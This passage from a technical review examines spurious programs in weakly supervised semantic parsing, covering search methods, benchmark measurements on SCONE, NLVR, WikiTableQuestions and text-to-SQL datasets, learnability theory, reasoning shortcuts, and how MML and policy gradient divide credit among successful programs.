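DPD searches exhaustively, without help from a trained parser. *Value-based Search in Execution Space for Mapping Instructions to Programs* (Muhlgay, Herzig and Berant, 2018) combines DPD's central idea with beam search. It uses SCONE, a dataset with three kinds of world, including the row of people in coloured hats and shirts. The parser is given up to five instructions in a row but only the first and last states of the world, so it can't check the result of each instruction.

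Their search groups partial programs by the *state* they lead to (the current world, the intermediate results and the actions taken so far). If the man in the yellow hat also wears a red shirt, a partial program that finds him by his hat and one that finds him by his shirt lead to the same state and share one place in the beam. In the world of people and hats, the search kept 32 states at a time but recorded an average of about 144,000 different programs, whereas an ordinary beam of the same size holds 32.

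Muhlgay and colleagues also trained a second network, called a *critic*, to estimate how likely the parser is to reach the target world from a given state. During training, the search ranks each state by adding this estimate to the probability that the parser reaches the state. Because the critic takes the target world as input, the search can keep a promising state that the parser alone would have ranked too low. The target world isn't available when the trained parser receives new instructions, so it uses ordinary beam search instead.

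The table gives accuracy on test sequences of five instructions, averaged over six training runs:

| Search used in training | People and hats | Chemicals in beakers | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 32 programs | 7.2% | 33.2% | 16.8% |
| Beam search, 64 programs | 12.3% | 36.3% | 25.8% |
| Expert parser that sees the target | 1.6% | 23.1% | 1.2% |
| States with a critic, 32 states | 28.2% | 64.8% | 43.0% |

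The beam searches in the first two rows included some random choices, which improved them. The critic accounts for most of the gain on beakers and tangrams. On people and hats, the critic and the grouping by state helped much only when combined. The combined runs still differed widely, with a standard deviation of 20.7 points, so the 28.2% is a rough figure. A version trained with REINFORCE, the basic form of policy gradient, found no correct programs to start learning from.

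The expert in the third row was another parser that saw the target world as part of its input. The main parser then learned from the programs this expert found. The expert had more information than beam search has, but the results were worse in every world. Muhlgay and colleagues suspect that the expert ignored the instructions and learned to reach the target by any actions that worked, which would have filled the training data with spurious programs.

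They did not count those programs, so the explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the difference between the two designs. The critic estimates how likely the *parser* is to succeed, and the parser chooses its actions based on the instructions, so a route to the target that is unrelated to the instructions should get a low score. Muhlgay and colleagues' claim that this eliminates the problem seems too strong, because if the parser already assigns a spurious program a high probability, the critic will give high scores to the states that lead to it.

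### Building fewer useless pieces

The question can also narrow the search. Ordinary beam search fills every group of partial programs before moving on to larger ones. For the question about Lincoln's birthplace, it will try the ship USS Lincoln as a meaning of "lincoln", although the ship is unlikely to appear in any finished program. Training compares only finished programs, so if none of them contains the ship, training doesn't lower the ship's score, and the parser may build it again the next time.

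Berant and Liang replaced the fixed order with an *agenda*, a list of partial programs still to be processed. The parser takes the highest-scoring partial program, combines it with those it has already processed, and adds the results to the agenda. It can finish a promising program without first building every small piece, but only if its scores identify which pieces are promising.

Berant and Liang taught the parser to do this by *imitation learning*, in which a system learns to copy an expert's decisions. The training data contained only questions and answers, so they had no expert to copy. Instead, they had the parser first process a question by itself, and used the finished program whose answer best matched the label as the demonstration. Training then raised the scores of the steps that build this program above those of the other items on the agenda. If the program was spurious, the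 parser learned to build its pieces first.

On the WebQuestions test set, the new parser took an average of 1,346 steps per question, compared with 18,127 for a parser with a fixed order, and ran about six times as fast. Their scores, which give partial credit for incomplete lists of answers, were almost the same, at 49.7% and 49.6%. When Berant and Liang trained the parser without demonstrations, using plain policy gradient on only the programs it sampled itself, its development score was 1.2% instead of 48.0%, because the samples almost never earned any reward.

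Zhang and colleagues saved work by reusing the shapes of earlier programs. Suppose the parser has found a consistent program for "Who ranked right after Turkey?" It finds Turkey in the `Nation` column, moves down one row and returns the nation there. Replacing `Nation` and `Turkey` with blanks leaves a pattern, called a *macro*, that also fits "Who took office right after Uriah Forrest?" For each new question, the parser looks up the 40 most similar questions it has already solved and tries only their macros. During the first round of training it falls back on the full set of rules if these fail, which happened for about 30% of the questions. (Later systems such as MAPO store whole successful programs in a memory buffer, which according to *A Survey on Table Question Answering* (2022) makes training faster and more stable.)

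With macros, the parser built about 1,300 partial programs per training question instead of 13,700, and training ran 11 times as fast. Test accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 42.7% for the full rules, although the full rules did slightly better on the development questions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' single neural parser, which appeared the same year, reached 43.3%.

The parser collects macros from any program that returns the right answer, so it can collect spurious patterns too. Zhang and colleagues examined the 34 most common macros and could find a clear meaning for only 29. One of the other five counts how many times the most common entry in a column appears. That number is usually small, and so are the answers to many questions, which is probably why the macro succeeded often enough to become common.

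### The price of a richer language

Reducing the search in this way excluded very few correct programs. Zhang and colleagues' parser found a consistent program for 81.0% of the training questions with the full rules and 75.6% with macros. They then wrote programs by hand for 300 questions and checked whether the parser's highest-scoring consistent program was correct. It was correct for 48.7% of these questions both with the full rules and with macros, so most of the programs that the macros excluded were probably spurious.

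Pasupat and Liang found something similar in 2015. When they allowed operations only if the question contained a matching trigger word, such as "total" for counting, the share of development questions with at least one candidate program that gave the right answer fell from 76.7% to 59.4%, but accuracy stayed at about 37%. They attribute the fall to losing programs with the wrong meaning.

The design of the language matters as well as its size. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* describes a new language for statements about images, in which related statements have related programs. Switching an existing parser to this language, with no other change, added 8 percentage points to its score on a test that counts a statement only if the parser judges it correctly for every image paired with it.

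But a restricted language can't express every question. The 2015 rules could not produce a program for "which players played the same position as ardo kreek". The more general rules of 2016 covered this question and many others, but they also let DPD find about 25,000 consistent programs for the average question. Pasupat and Liang still had to forbid some uses of counting, because counting a set with one member always gives 1 and a table contains many such sets. Without this restriction, there would have been vastly more spurious programs.

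## Measuring how many of these programs are spurious

The share of spurious programs depends on what researchers count. They have looked for spurious programs among all the consistent programs for a training question, among the programs a trained parser prefers, and among the programs behind test answers marked correct. These rates can differ widely even for one parser. Suppose a question has one correct program and nine spurious ones. Then 90% of its consistent programs are spurious, but if the parser ranks the correct program first, its answer doesn't come from a spurious one.

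### Among all consistent programs

Pasupat and Liang found roughly 25,000 consistent programs for the average training question in WikiTableQuestions, but many of these are different ways of writing the same computation. To see how many differ, they ran the programs on 30 altered versions of each table and grouped programs whose answers matched on every version. This produced an average of 1,237 groups per question. Using 300 altered tables instead would have moved only 5% of the programs out of their original groups, so 30 tables were nearly enough.

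Unless a question is ambiguous, at most one group should contain its correct programs, which leaves more than 1,200 groups of wrong ones. But the correct group tends to be large. It held about 3,000 programs on average, whereas spreading 25,000 programs evenly over 1,237 groups would put about 20 in each.

The averages of 3,000 correct programs and 25,000 consistent programs come from different sets of questions, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the share of consistent programs that are correct. The 25,000 covers all 14,152 training questions, while the 3,000 appears to cover only the 252 for which Pasupat and Liang had written a correct program by hand. The sizes of the correct groups also had a standard deviation of about 8,000, so a few questions with very large groups probably account for much of the average. The share for a typical question could be well below the 12% that the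 division gives.

The 252 questions also exclude some of the most misleading ones, the 48 for which Pasupat and Liang could not write a program. If the formal language has no correct program for a question, every consistent program the search finds is spurious, so a learner trained on that question can only learn something wrong.

Guu and colleagues found an average of at least 1,600 consistent programs per example in SCONE, a dataset of instructions about small worlds, such as a group of people in hats. There are so many because a program can identify the same person by hat, shirt or position. If each action can be written in four ways, a sequence of five actions can be written as 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 programs, and with five ways the total is 3,125.

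Guu and colleagues describe almost all of these programs as spurious but don't report how many are correct. The term "spurious" also covers very different degrees of error. It applies both to a program that ignores the wording of all five instructions and to one that follows four correctly but picks out the right person by the wrong feature in the fifth. The parser would still learn mostly correct things from the second program.

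### Among the programs that a parser prefers

A spurious program does little damage if the parser gives it almost no probability. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring what matters for learning by checking the consistent program their parser scored highest. It was correct for 48.7% of 300 table questions. For the rest, the parser either preferred a spurious program or found no consistent program, so the share of spurious choices was below 51.3%. With only 300 questions, the margin of error is about six percentage points in either direction.

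Guu and colleagues give an example from SCONE. The instruction is for a man in a purple shirt and red hat to move to the right of a man in a red shirt and yellow hat. A parser trained with ordinary beam search and maximum marginal likelihood assigned probability 0.887 to a program that moves the second person to position 2. This program produces the right final scene without using any of the colours. None of the parser's six most probable programs was correct.

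A single example can't show how common spurious programs are, and Guu and colleagues presumably chose this one because it was clear. But they report that, on test instructions, this parser referred to people only by position and never by shirt or hat, so the example was probably not a fluke.

### Several images for one sentence

Each example in NLVR (Natural Language for Visual Reasoning), a dataset released in 2017, pairs a sentence such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall" with an image and a true-or-false label. An image has three boxes, each containing one to eight objects that differ in colour, shape, size and position. The parsers described here receive a structured list of the objects instead of the picture. The training set has 3,163 sentences.

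A program unrelated to the sentence has about a one in two chance of returning the right label for an image. NLVR pairs every sentence with four images, and *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* points out that the chance of matching all four labels at random is only 1 in 16. Out of 160 programs that return labels at random, about ten would still pass.

The four images also give a better way to score a parser. *Accuracy* is the percentage of images for which the parser gives the right label. *Consistency* is the percentage of sentences for which it gives the right label on all four images. (This is a property of a parser's results on a group of images, whereas a consistent program only has to match the label it is tested against.)

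*Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* compares several parsers on both measures, including one that Pradeep Dasigi and colleagues built in 2019. These are the results on the public test set:

| Parser | Accuracy | Consistency | Right labels from programs that fail on another image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract examples (2018) | 81.7% | 60.1% | 26% |
| Abstract examples with reranking (2018) | 84.0% | 65.0% | 23% |
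| Dasigi and colleagues (2019) | 82.4% | 61.3% | 26% |
| Dasigi's parser with a new program language (2021) | 86.0% | 69.6% | 19% |
| New language and a reward for consistent wording (2021) | 86.3% | 71.0% | 18% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because the parser produces one program per sentence and runs it on all four images. For the 2018 parser with reranking, 65.0 of its 84.0 points of accuracy come from sentences it got right on every image. The other 19.0 points come from programs that gave a wrong label for another image of the same sentence. Assuming the labels are right, these programs don't express the sentence's meaning, so about 23% of the parser's right answers came from spurious programs.

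This is a minimum, because some wrong programs give the right answer on all four images. But ambiguous sentences can make a reasonable program look wrong. For example, "there are 2" was sometimes parsed as "exactly 2" when the labels required "at least 2". Each test set has only about 270 sentences, so the difference between 69.6% and 71.0% is about four sentences, although that difference is an average over ten training runs.

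Consistency is most useful for identifying parsers that have learned almost nothing. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* reports that one earlier training method reached 53.2% accuracy on the development set but only 7.1% consistency. Always answering "true" would have given 55.3% accuracy, and independent guesses that are right 53.2% of the time would be right on all four images about 8.0% of the time.

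The same happened when the paper's own method rewarded a program for each image separately. Accuracy was 58.2% and consistency 11.2%, almost exactly what guessing would produce. When the reward required all four labels to be right, accuracy rose to 85.7% and consistency to 67.4%.

### The cost in accuracy

Another way to measure the damage is to train a parser on answers, train it again on correct programs, and compare the results. Yih and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of this kind on WebQSP, their version of WebQuestions with programs added. They used the same parser, 3,098 training questions and 1,639 test questions in both cases, and changed only how training scored the candidate programs:

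- With answers alone, a candidate's score was based on how well its answers matched the labelled ones.
- With annotated programs, the score was the same, except that it fell to zero if the candidate wasn't consistent with the expert's program.

The second rule removes the reward for most spurious programs. It raised the share of completely correct answers by about five percentage points and the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for incomplete lists, from 66.8% to 71.7%.

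The parser trained on answers often predicted the right relation but could predict a related one instead. For a question about the songs that Justin Bieber wrote, it used the relation for an artist's tracks instead of the one for a composer's works. The two relations return overlapping lists, so the wrong program can earn a high score in training.

The parsers probably differed by more than five points in how well they understood the questions, because the test also scored only their answers and counted lucky ones as correct. Yih and colleagues suspect that the size of Freebase matters too. It has many paths from an entity to an answer, and annotated programs rule out most of them. They expect annotated programs to help less in domains with few such paths.

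The result also applies only to questions that experts could turn into a program. Yih and colleagues' annotators couldn't do this for 1,073 of the 5,810 original questions. Some, such as "where did romans go?", had no clear meaning, and others asked for things that Freebase doesn't contain.

Shi and colleagues used their experts' queries to create SQUALL, a dataset of 11,276 questions from WikiTableQuestions with SQL programs. A parser trained on SQUALL answered 54.1% of the WikiTableQuestions test questions correctly, compared with 48.8% for the best earlier parser trained on answers. Both parsers used BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text.

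This gap is about the same size as the one on WebQSP, but it is weaker evidence because the two parsers had different designs. Shi and colleagues' parser also learned from *alignments*, in which the experts had marked the words that correspond to each part of a query. The alignments alone added 2.3 points, which leaves about three for everything else. However, the parser was at a disadvantage in having fewer training questions, because the experts couldn't write a query for every question.

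SQUALL also makes it possible to compare a parser's programs with the experts'. On development questions, a parser without BERT gave the right answer 61.3% of the time but produced the expert's exact query only 42.2% of the time. The programs that make up the 19.1-point difference could be spurious, or they could be correct but written differently, such as one that sorts a column and takes the first entry where the expert asked for the maximum. If all the experts' queries are correct, the comparison shows only that between 0% and 31% of the parser's right answers came from spurious programs.

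The gap grew when Shi and colleagues removed all queries of a certain shape from training and tested the parser on questions whose reference queries had that shape. Averaged over the ten most common shapes, the parser gave the right answer 57.3% of the time and produced the exact reference query 26.1% of the time. It may have found other valid ways to compute the answer, or reached it by chance more often.

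### Right results on one database

A better test is to run the parser's program and the expert's on other data and check whether they still return the same results. Much of this work concerns *text-to-SQL* systems, which translate questions into SQL. Most of these systems learn from annotated programs, but the usual test still compares results on a single database, so a spurious program can pass.

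Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, measured how often this happens on Spider, a text-to-SQL dataset with 1,034 development questions. They took the queries of 21 systems and compared each with the expert's query on an average of 42 randomly generated databases. This table shows the percentage of questions for which a system's query passed on the original database but failed on at least one of the others:

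| Difficulty of the question | Average system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Medium | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Hard | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Extra hard | 11.0% | 17.6% |
| All questions | 6.5% | 9.0% |

These are percentages of all questions, including those the system got wrong. The rate is higher as a share of accepted queries. If a system's queries are accepted for 65% of questions and 6.5% of questions are false acceptances, one in ten accepted queries is wrong. Spurious programs are probably also more common in parsers trained on answers alone, since nothing in their training rules such programs out.

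Spider's official measure compares the parts of queries instead of their results. To check their own method, Zhong and colleagues examined 100 queries that it accepted but the official measure rejected. All 100 were equivalent to the expert's query, though with a sample of that size, the error rate among such queries could still be up to about 3%.

Testing on random data can also be too strict. In a database of basketball results, a query for games that team A won and a query for games in which A scored more points mean the same thing. A random database might contain a game that A won with fewer points, and the two queries would return different results. Zhong and colleagues argue that this is rarely a problem, because systems tend to use the column that the question mentions.

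*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced random data with a program that searches for a small database on which two queries give different results. It lowered the reported accuracy of ten systems on BIRD, a harder text-to-SQL benchmark with realistic databases, by between 11.3% and 14.2%.

The search only shows that two queries differ, not which one is wrong, so this is not the rate of spurious programs. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that the expert's query was often the wrong one. One question asks for the date of birth of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The expert meant to exclude patients whose result was `-` or `+-`, but wrote the condition as `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQL treats the second part as false, so the query excludes only the first group. The expert's query is itself a spurious program, because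 on BIRD's database it returns the same date as a system's query that excludes both groups. All ten systems produced queries that differ from the expert's.

In another case, one query counts male patients who meet certain conditions and the other counts their examinations. Both return 2 on BIRD's database. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both readings of the question defensible, so neither query is clearly spurious.

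### Errors in the reference answers

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger audit, in which an AI agent flagged suspicious examples and human SQL experts made the final decisions. The audit found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD's smaller development set and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider. These errors are in the questions, the background information or the reference queries, so they aren't a count of the spurious queries that systems produce. But they limit how accurately anyone can count those, because a correct program can be marked wrong when the reference query is wrong. The audit also classed 78 of the 498 BIRD examples as ambiguous or unclear about what the output should contain.

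Jin and colleagues then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD examples. In six, they had to change the data as well, because a wrong query would otherwise have returned the right result. One question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so a query that sorts them puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes. No lap in the original data was long enough for this to matter, so Jin and colleagues added one of just over 11 minutes.

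They reran 16 systems on the corrected sample. On average, 16.4 of a system's 100 answers went from wrong to right and 8.0 went from right to wrong. The answers that became wrong include spurious queries that the new data exposed, but also queries that had repeated the expert's mistake, such as two that counted duplicates the same way the original reference did. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to joint first.

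The number of errors found also depends on how thoroughly the auditors check. An earlier audit of the same 498 BIRD examples, by SQL experts at the company Arcwise, found 161 faulty ones, about 100 fewer than Jin and colleagues found. *SALUS* (2026) introduces another collection of known errors in BIRD's development set, including 134 incorrect reference queries. One of these queries returns a single bank account although several fit the question, so the benchmark would mark a parser wrong for correctly returning all of them.

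## When answers are enough to identify the right program

The average question in WikiTableQuestions has more than 1,200 groups of wrong programs that return the right answer, yet parsers trained on these questions have answered over 40% of new ones correctly. A single example isn't enough to identify the right program. But a parser uses the same weights for every example, so an interpretation of a phrase gains a lasting advantage only if it works in most of the examples that contain the phrase.

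Guu and colleagues argue in a footnote that the effects of spurious programs on the weights may cancel out. If several instructions mention a yellow hat, for example, then for each instruction the learner can find a correct program that selects the person by the hat. These correct programs all push the weights in the same direction, while the spurious programs have no common pattern.

Suppose three instructions mention "the man in the yellow hat", and he wears a red shirt in the first scene, a blue one in the second and a green one in the third. The parser can read the phrase in four ways and gives each a probability of 0.25. In the first scene, "yellow hat" and "red shirt" both pick out the right man, so each has half of the probability that belongs to consistent programs. Maximum marginal likelihood pushes each reading by its share among the consistent programs minus its current probability.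 That is 0.5 − 0.25 for these two readings and 0 − 0.25 for the others. Over the three scenes, the pushes add up like this:

| Reading of the phrase | Red-shirt scene | Blue-shirt scene | Green-shirt scene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow hat | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Red shirt | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Blue shirt | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Green shirt | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

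Each wrong reading gains in one scene and loses in the other two. If the man had worn a red shirt in every scene, "red shirt" would also have ended at +0.75, and the examples would have given no reason to prefer the hat.

The argument assumes that the search finds the correct program in each scene. If the beam drops it, the parser can learn only from spurious programs. Guu and colleagues trained a parser with ordinary beam search on roughly 3,700 examples from the world of people and hats, and it still learned to refer to people only by position. The result also depends on how training divides credit among the programs it finds.

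### How much one answer rules out

Suppose a search produces 10,000 wrong programs for a true-or-false statement, and each has a 50% chance of matching the label in any given world. With four independent worlds, the number NLVR provides for each sentence, one in 16 wrong programs would match every label on average, or about 625. It takes 14 worlds to bring the expected number below one.

An answer that names an entity rules out far more wrong programs. If the answer is one of 20 nations and the wrong programs return each nation equally often, about 500 of the 10,000 wrong programs remain after one table, 25 after two and about one after three. In *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019) consider accidental success a less serious problem than finding a successful program at all when a task tests each program on several inputs.

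These calculations are optimistic because wrong programs don't return answers at random. Many of them are nearly right. For the statement that a yellow item is not touching any wall, a program that checks only for a yellow item gives the wrong label only when there are yellow items and they all touch a wall. If that happens in 10% of scenes, the program has a probability of 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.66, of labeling four scenes correctly.

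Now suppose that 100 of the 10,000 wrong programs are near misses of this kind and the other 9,900 are unrelated programs that match the label half the time. Four scenes leave about 619 unrelated programs and 66 near misses. Ten scenes leave about 10 unrelated programs and 35 near misses. Adding scenes therefore removes the unrelated programs quickly, and most of the wrong programs that remain are near misses, whose errors are hard to notice.

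The worlds in real datasets also resemble one another. Two medal tables usually have the same columns in the same order, with the strongest nation at the top, so a program that gets the right answer on one by accident is likely to do so on the other. Each question in WikiTableQuestions also comes with only one table, so a phrase is tested in several worlds only when questions about other tables happen to use it.

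### What the learnability theorems require

A similar problem arises in classification when each training example comes with a set of possible labels, only one of which is right. A news photograph whose caption names three people, for example, gives three candidate names for each face. Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, studied this setting and introduced a measure called the *ambiguity degree*:

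γ = the largest value of P(ℓ is in the candidate set | input *x*, true label *y*), over all inputs *x* and wrong labels ℓ

If γ is 0, the candidate sets contain no wrong labels. If γ is 1, some wrong label can appear with the right one every time, or with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If γ is between 0 and 1, a wrong prediction falls outside the candidate set with probability at least 1 − γ, so enough examples will show that it is wrong.

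Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, proved that γ below 1 is enough for learning, provided the learner chooses the classifier whose predictions fall outside the candidate sets least often. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/θ, where θ = ln(2/(1 + γ)). This factor is about 2.4 times as large at γ = 0.5 as it is with no wrong candidates, 14 times as large at 0.9 and 138 times at 0.99. The number of possible labels matters much less because it enters only through its natural logarithm, which is about 35 even for 10<sup>15</sup> programs.

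Wang, Ning and Roth (2020), in *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals*, cover a wider range of training signals. They require that different labels lead to measurably different distributions of the signal, a condition they call *separation*. In one of their examples, a signal with two values distinguishes three labels because the labels produce the first value 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. They show that learning can become arbitrarily hard without separation. Their theory also allows the right label to be missing from the candidates sometimes, as long as it still appears more often than any wrong label by a fixed margin.

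For a semantic parser, both conditions fail if the input is a question and its table. The table and the answer determine which programs are consistent, so a spurious program is in the candidate set every time, and γ is 1. The conditions are easier to meet if the input is the question alone and the table varies at random. γ is then the highest probability that a wrong program agrees with the right one on a random table. But most parsers need the table as input to determine which columns exist.

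Liu and Dietterich also give a weaker condition, under which a fixed share of every wrong classifier's mistakes must fall outside the candidate sets. A parser that always reads "yellow hat" as "red shirt" is wrong in all three scenes above, and its errors show in the results of two. But a more flexible parser could read the phrase as "red shirt" in the first scene, "blue shirt" in the second and "green shirt" in the third. It would be wrong every time, and none of its errors would show in the results. Liu and Dietterich prove that if the learner can represent a classifier that makes mistakes but whose predictions always fall inside the candidate sets, choosing the classifier with the fewest visible errors does not guarantee learning. The cancellation argument therefore needs a parser that can't learn a separate reading for each scene.

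Semantic parsing breaks several other assumptions. Both theories assume that the learner can represent the true classifier, but Pasupat and Liang could not write a program for 48 of 300 table questions. Both also assume independent examples, but all Geoquery questions share one database. Liu and Dietterich assume that the right label is always among the candidates, which fails when the labelled answer is wrong or the beam drops the correct program. Neither theory accounts for search. They describe what a learner could infer from the candidate sets if it could compare every classifier, so they can explain why training on answers might work but don't predict how well a particular parser will do.

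### Coincidences that more data does not remove

Agarwal and colleagues give the question "Which nation won the most silver medal?" with a table in which the USA has the most silver medals, the most gold medals and the first rank. A program that looks for any of these three returns "USA". Gold and silver have the same leader only by coincidence, and even in this table Britain has the second-most golds while China has the second-most silvers. Some other medal tables will have different leaders in gold and silver, so their answers will distinguish the two programs.

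Gold and rank agree because people usually rank nations by gold medals in these tables. A program that looks for the first rank will therefore correctly answer "Which nation won the most gold medals?" on such tables, and adding more of them would only reward the program again. To expose the mistake, somebody has to find or construct a table that follows another rule, such as ranking by total medals.

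Adding a different kind of question may not help either. Wang and colleagues show that mixing two training signals separates a pair of labels only if at least one signal already does, unless the learner has information about how the signals are related. Without that information, if neither ordinary questions nor true-or-false statements about the same tables can distinguish rank from gold medals, a mixture of the two can't either.

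### Reasoning shortcuts

The same problem occurs in *neuro-symbolic* systems, in which a neural network recognises concepts in an input and fixed rules compute a label from them. The designer supplies the rules, and the network has to learn what their symbols refer to. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a network fits the training labels as well as possible with the wrong concepts. Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car will still stop whenever it should. But an ambulance that uses the same network and may ignore red lights in an emergency will drive on when there are people in the road.

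DeepProbLog, one of the systems they tested, learns by maximum marginal likelihood, with concepts in place of programs.

Marconato and colleagues derive a formula for counting shortcuts and give a simple example. The network receives three bits and outputs three bits, and a fixed rule labels the output by whether its number of 1s is odd or even. The label is correct if it matches the input's parity. For each of the eight possible inputs, four of the eight possible outputs give the right label, so 4<sup>8</sup> = 65,536 mappings are right for every input. Only one of them reproduces the input bits. More data can't help, because the training data already include every possible input.

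Marconato and colleagues trained three systems on this task until they had 30 nearly perfect runs of each, and every run had learned a shortcut. When they made the networks treat the concepts separately, none of the runs learned a shortcut. A single function that reads each bit separately can only copy the bit, flip it, always return 0 or always return 1, and only copying gives the right label for all eight inputs.

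In other tasks, more varied data is enough. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learns to read handwritten digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so the network can read the four digits in 60 ways and still get both sums right. Adding 4 + 2 = 6 to the training data leaves six ways, and adding 2 + 2 = 4 as well leaves only the correct one. The examples narrow the choice because they share digits, just as the three instructions shared a yellow hat.

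Adding a second task can also make answers enough to identify the right program. In the 2023 experiments, on a small set of digit pairs, all three systems scored about 0 out of 100 for recognising the digits when they learned only from sums, though one scored 99.5 for the sums. When the systems had to get both the sum and the product right, their scores for the digits rose to between 98 and 100.

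Later work has made it easier to assess the risk of shortcuts in advance. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes a tool that counts the shortcuts a task allows, and *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) extends the count to networks that assign each input to the nearest of several prototypes. But according to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, preventing shortcuts without a lot of extra labelling is still an open problem.

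A reasoning shortcut is worse than a single spurious program because it fits the whole training set, so no training example contradicts it. The Geoquery parser that took "sparse" to refer to elevation had learned such a shortcut.

### Programs that always agree

In the extreme case, two programs give the same answer in every possible world. A program that looks for nations with more than two medals always returns the same list as one that looks for at least three, because medal counts are whole numbers. The two programs cannot be distinguished by their answers, and a parser that only has to answer questions can use either. The overview of reasoning shortcuts makes the same point about labels. A shortcut does no harm if a user needs only correct labels, but it can mislead someone who reads the concepts as an explanation or reuses them for another task.

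The set of possible worlds depends on where people will use the parser. "First rank" and "most gold medals" are interchangeable for someone who only asks about tables ranked by gold. For anyone else, a parser that treats them as the same has learned the wrong meaning, and no one could have detected the error from its training answers.

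## How the update rule divides credit among successful programs

In the yellow hat example, the three scenes were enough because the parser began with the same probability for every reading. Real parsers rarely start with equal probabilities. When a search finds several programs that return the labelled answer, training raises the probability of some far more than others, depending on which ones the parser already prefers. Guu and colleagues compared how maximum marginal likelihood (MML) and policy gradient divide credit among these programs, and proposed a way to divide it more equally.

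### One probability, two objectives

With a binary reward, MML and policy gradient start from the same quantity, the probability that the parser writes a successful program:

*G*(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *R*(*z*) *p*(*z* | *x*)

Here *R*(*z*) is 1 if program *z* returns the labelled answer *y* and 0 otherwise. Policy gradient maximises the sum of this probability over the training examples, and MML maximises the sum of its logarithm:

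*J*<sub>RL</sub> = Σ<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> *G*(*x*, *y*)

*J*<sub>MML</sub> = Σ<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> log *G*(*x*, *y*)

The logarithm in the MML objective gives hard questions more weight. Suppose the parser succeeds with probability 0.5 on one question and 0.01 on another, and an update could raise either probability by 0.01. Either change would raise the policy-gradient objective by 0.01, but the MML objective would rise by about 0.02 for the first question and 0.69 for the second.

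The gradients of the two objectives have the same form:

∇*J* = Σ<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *q*(*z*) *R*(*z*) ∇log *p*(*z* | *x*)

Each term pushes up the probability of one successful program, and *q*(*z*) is that program's *gradient weight*. For a successful program, the weights are:

*q*<sub>RL</sub>(*z*) = *p*(*z* | *x*)

*q*<sub>MML</sub>(*z*) = *p*(*z* | *x*) / *G*(*x*, *y*)

Under policy gradient, the weights for one question add up to *G*, so a question that the parser almost never gets right has almost no influence. Under MML, they add up to 1 for every question with at least one successful program. Both methods divide the credit among a question's successful programs in the same proportions.

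*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) revisits the comparison for language models that learn from whether their answers are right or wrong. Its method, MaxRL, samples several attempts at a problem, adds up the updates from the successful ones, and divides the sum by the number of successes. REINFORCE divides the same sum by the number of attempts, so with 2 successes in 16 attempts, MaxRL's update is eight times as large. The more attempts MaxRL samples, the closer its average update comes to the MML gradient. On four mathematics tests, two small language models trained with MaxRL did as well as or better than the same models trained with GRPO. GRPO is a widely used form of policy gradient whose weights for hard problems fall between those of REINFORCE and MML.

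In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) are less convinced that the logarithm matters. They show that several popular algorithms, including REINFORCE and GRPO, each maximise an increasing function of the same success probability, and they see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the probability itself. A flexible enough model maximises all these objectives by putting all its probability on answers marked correct. MaxRL's results suggest that the choice of function affects how far training gets in practice.

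Davis and Recht's argument implies that a semantic parser with all its probability on spurious programs scores as well on the training questions as one with all its probability on correct programs, whichever objective the designer picks. The parser that training produces depends on where it starts and how the updates change it.

MML's equal treatment of questions also has a drawback. Some questions have no correct program in the parser's language. If the search finds only spurious programs for such a question, MML gives them a total weight of 1, even if the parser assigns them very low probability. Policy gradient would give them almost no weight in that case.

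### The three worlds of SCONE

Guu and colleagues ran their experiments on SCONE, the dataset of instructions about small worlds. Long, Pasupat and Liang built SCONE for their 2016 paper, *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections*, by generating random sequences of five actions and paying Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to describe each change.

| World | Contents | Actions | Examples | Typical wording |
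|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemy | Beakers of coloured chemicals | Pour, drain, mix | 4,560 | "throw the rest out" |
| Tangrams | A row of shapes | Add, remove, swap | 4,989 | "undo" |
| Scene | People in coloured shirts and hats | Enter, leave, move, trade hats | 4,402 | "he moves back" |

Many of the instructions make sense only in light of earlier ones, as Long and colleagues intended. In early trials, workers tended to write phrases like "beaker 2", which was clearer than "it" and hardly longer. For Scene, the designers therefore removed every visual sign of absolute position and let the people in the scene move only to places next to other people. Workers then described a place by who stood beside it.

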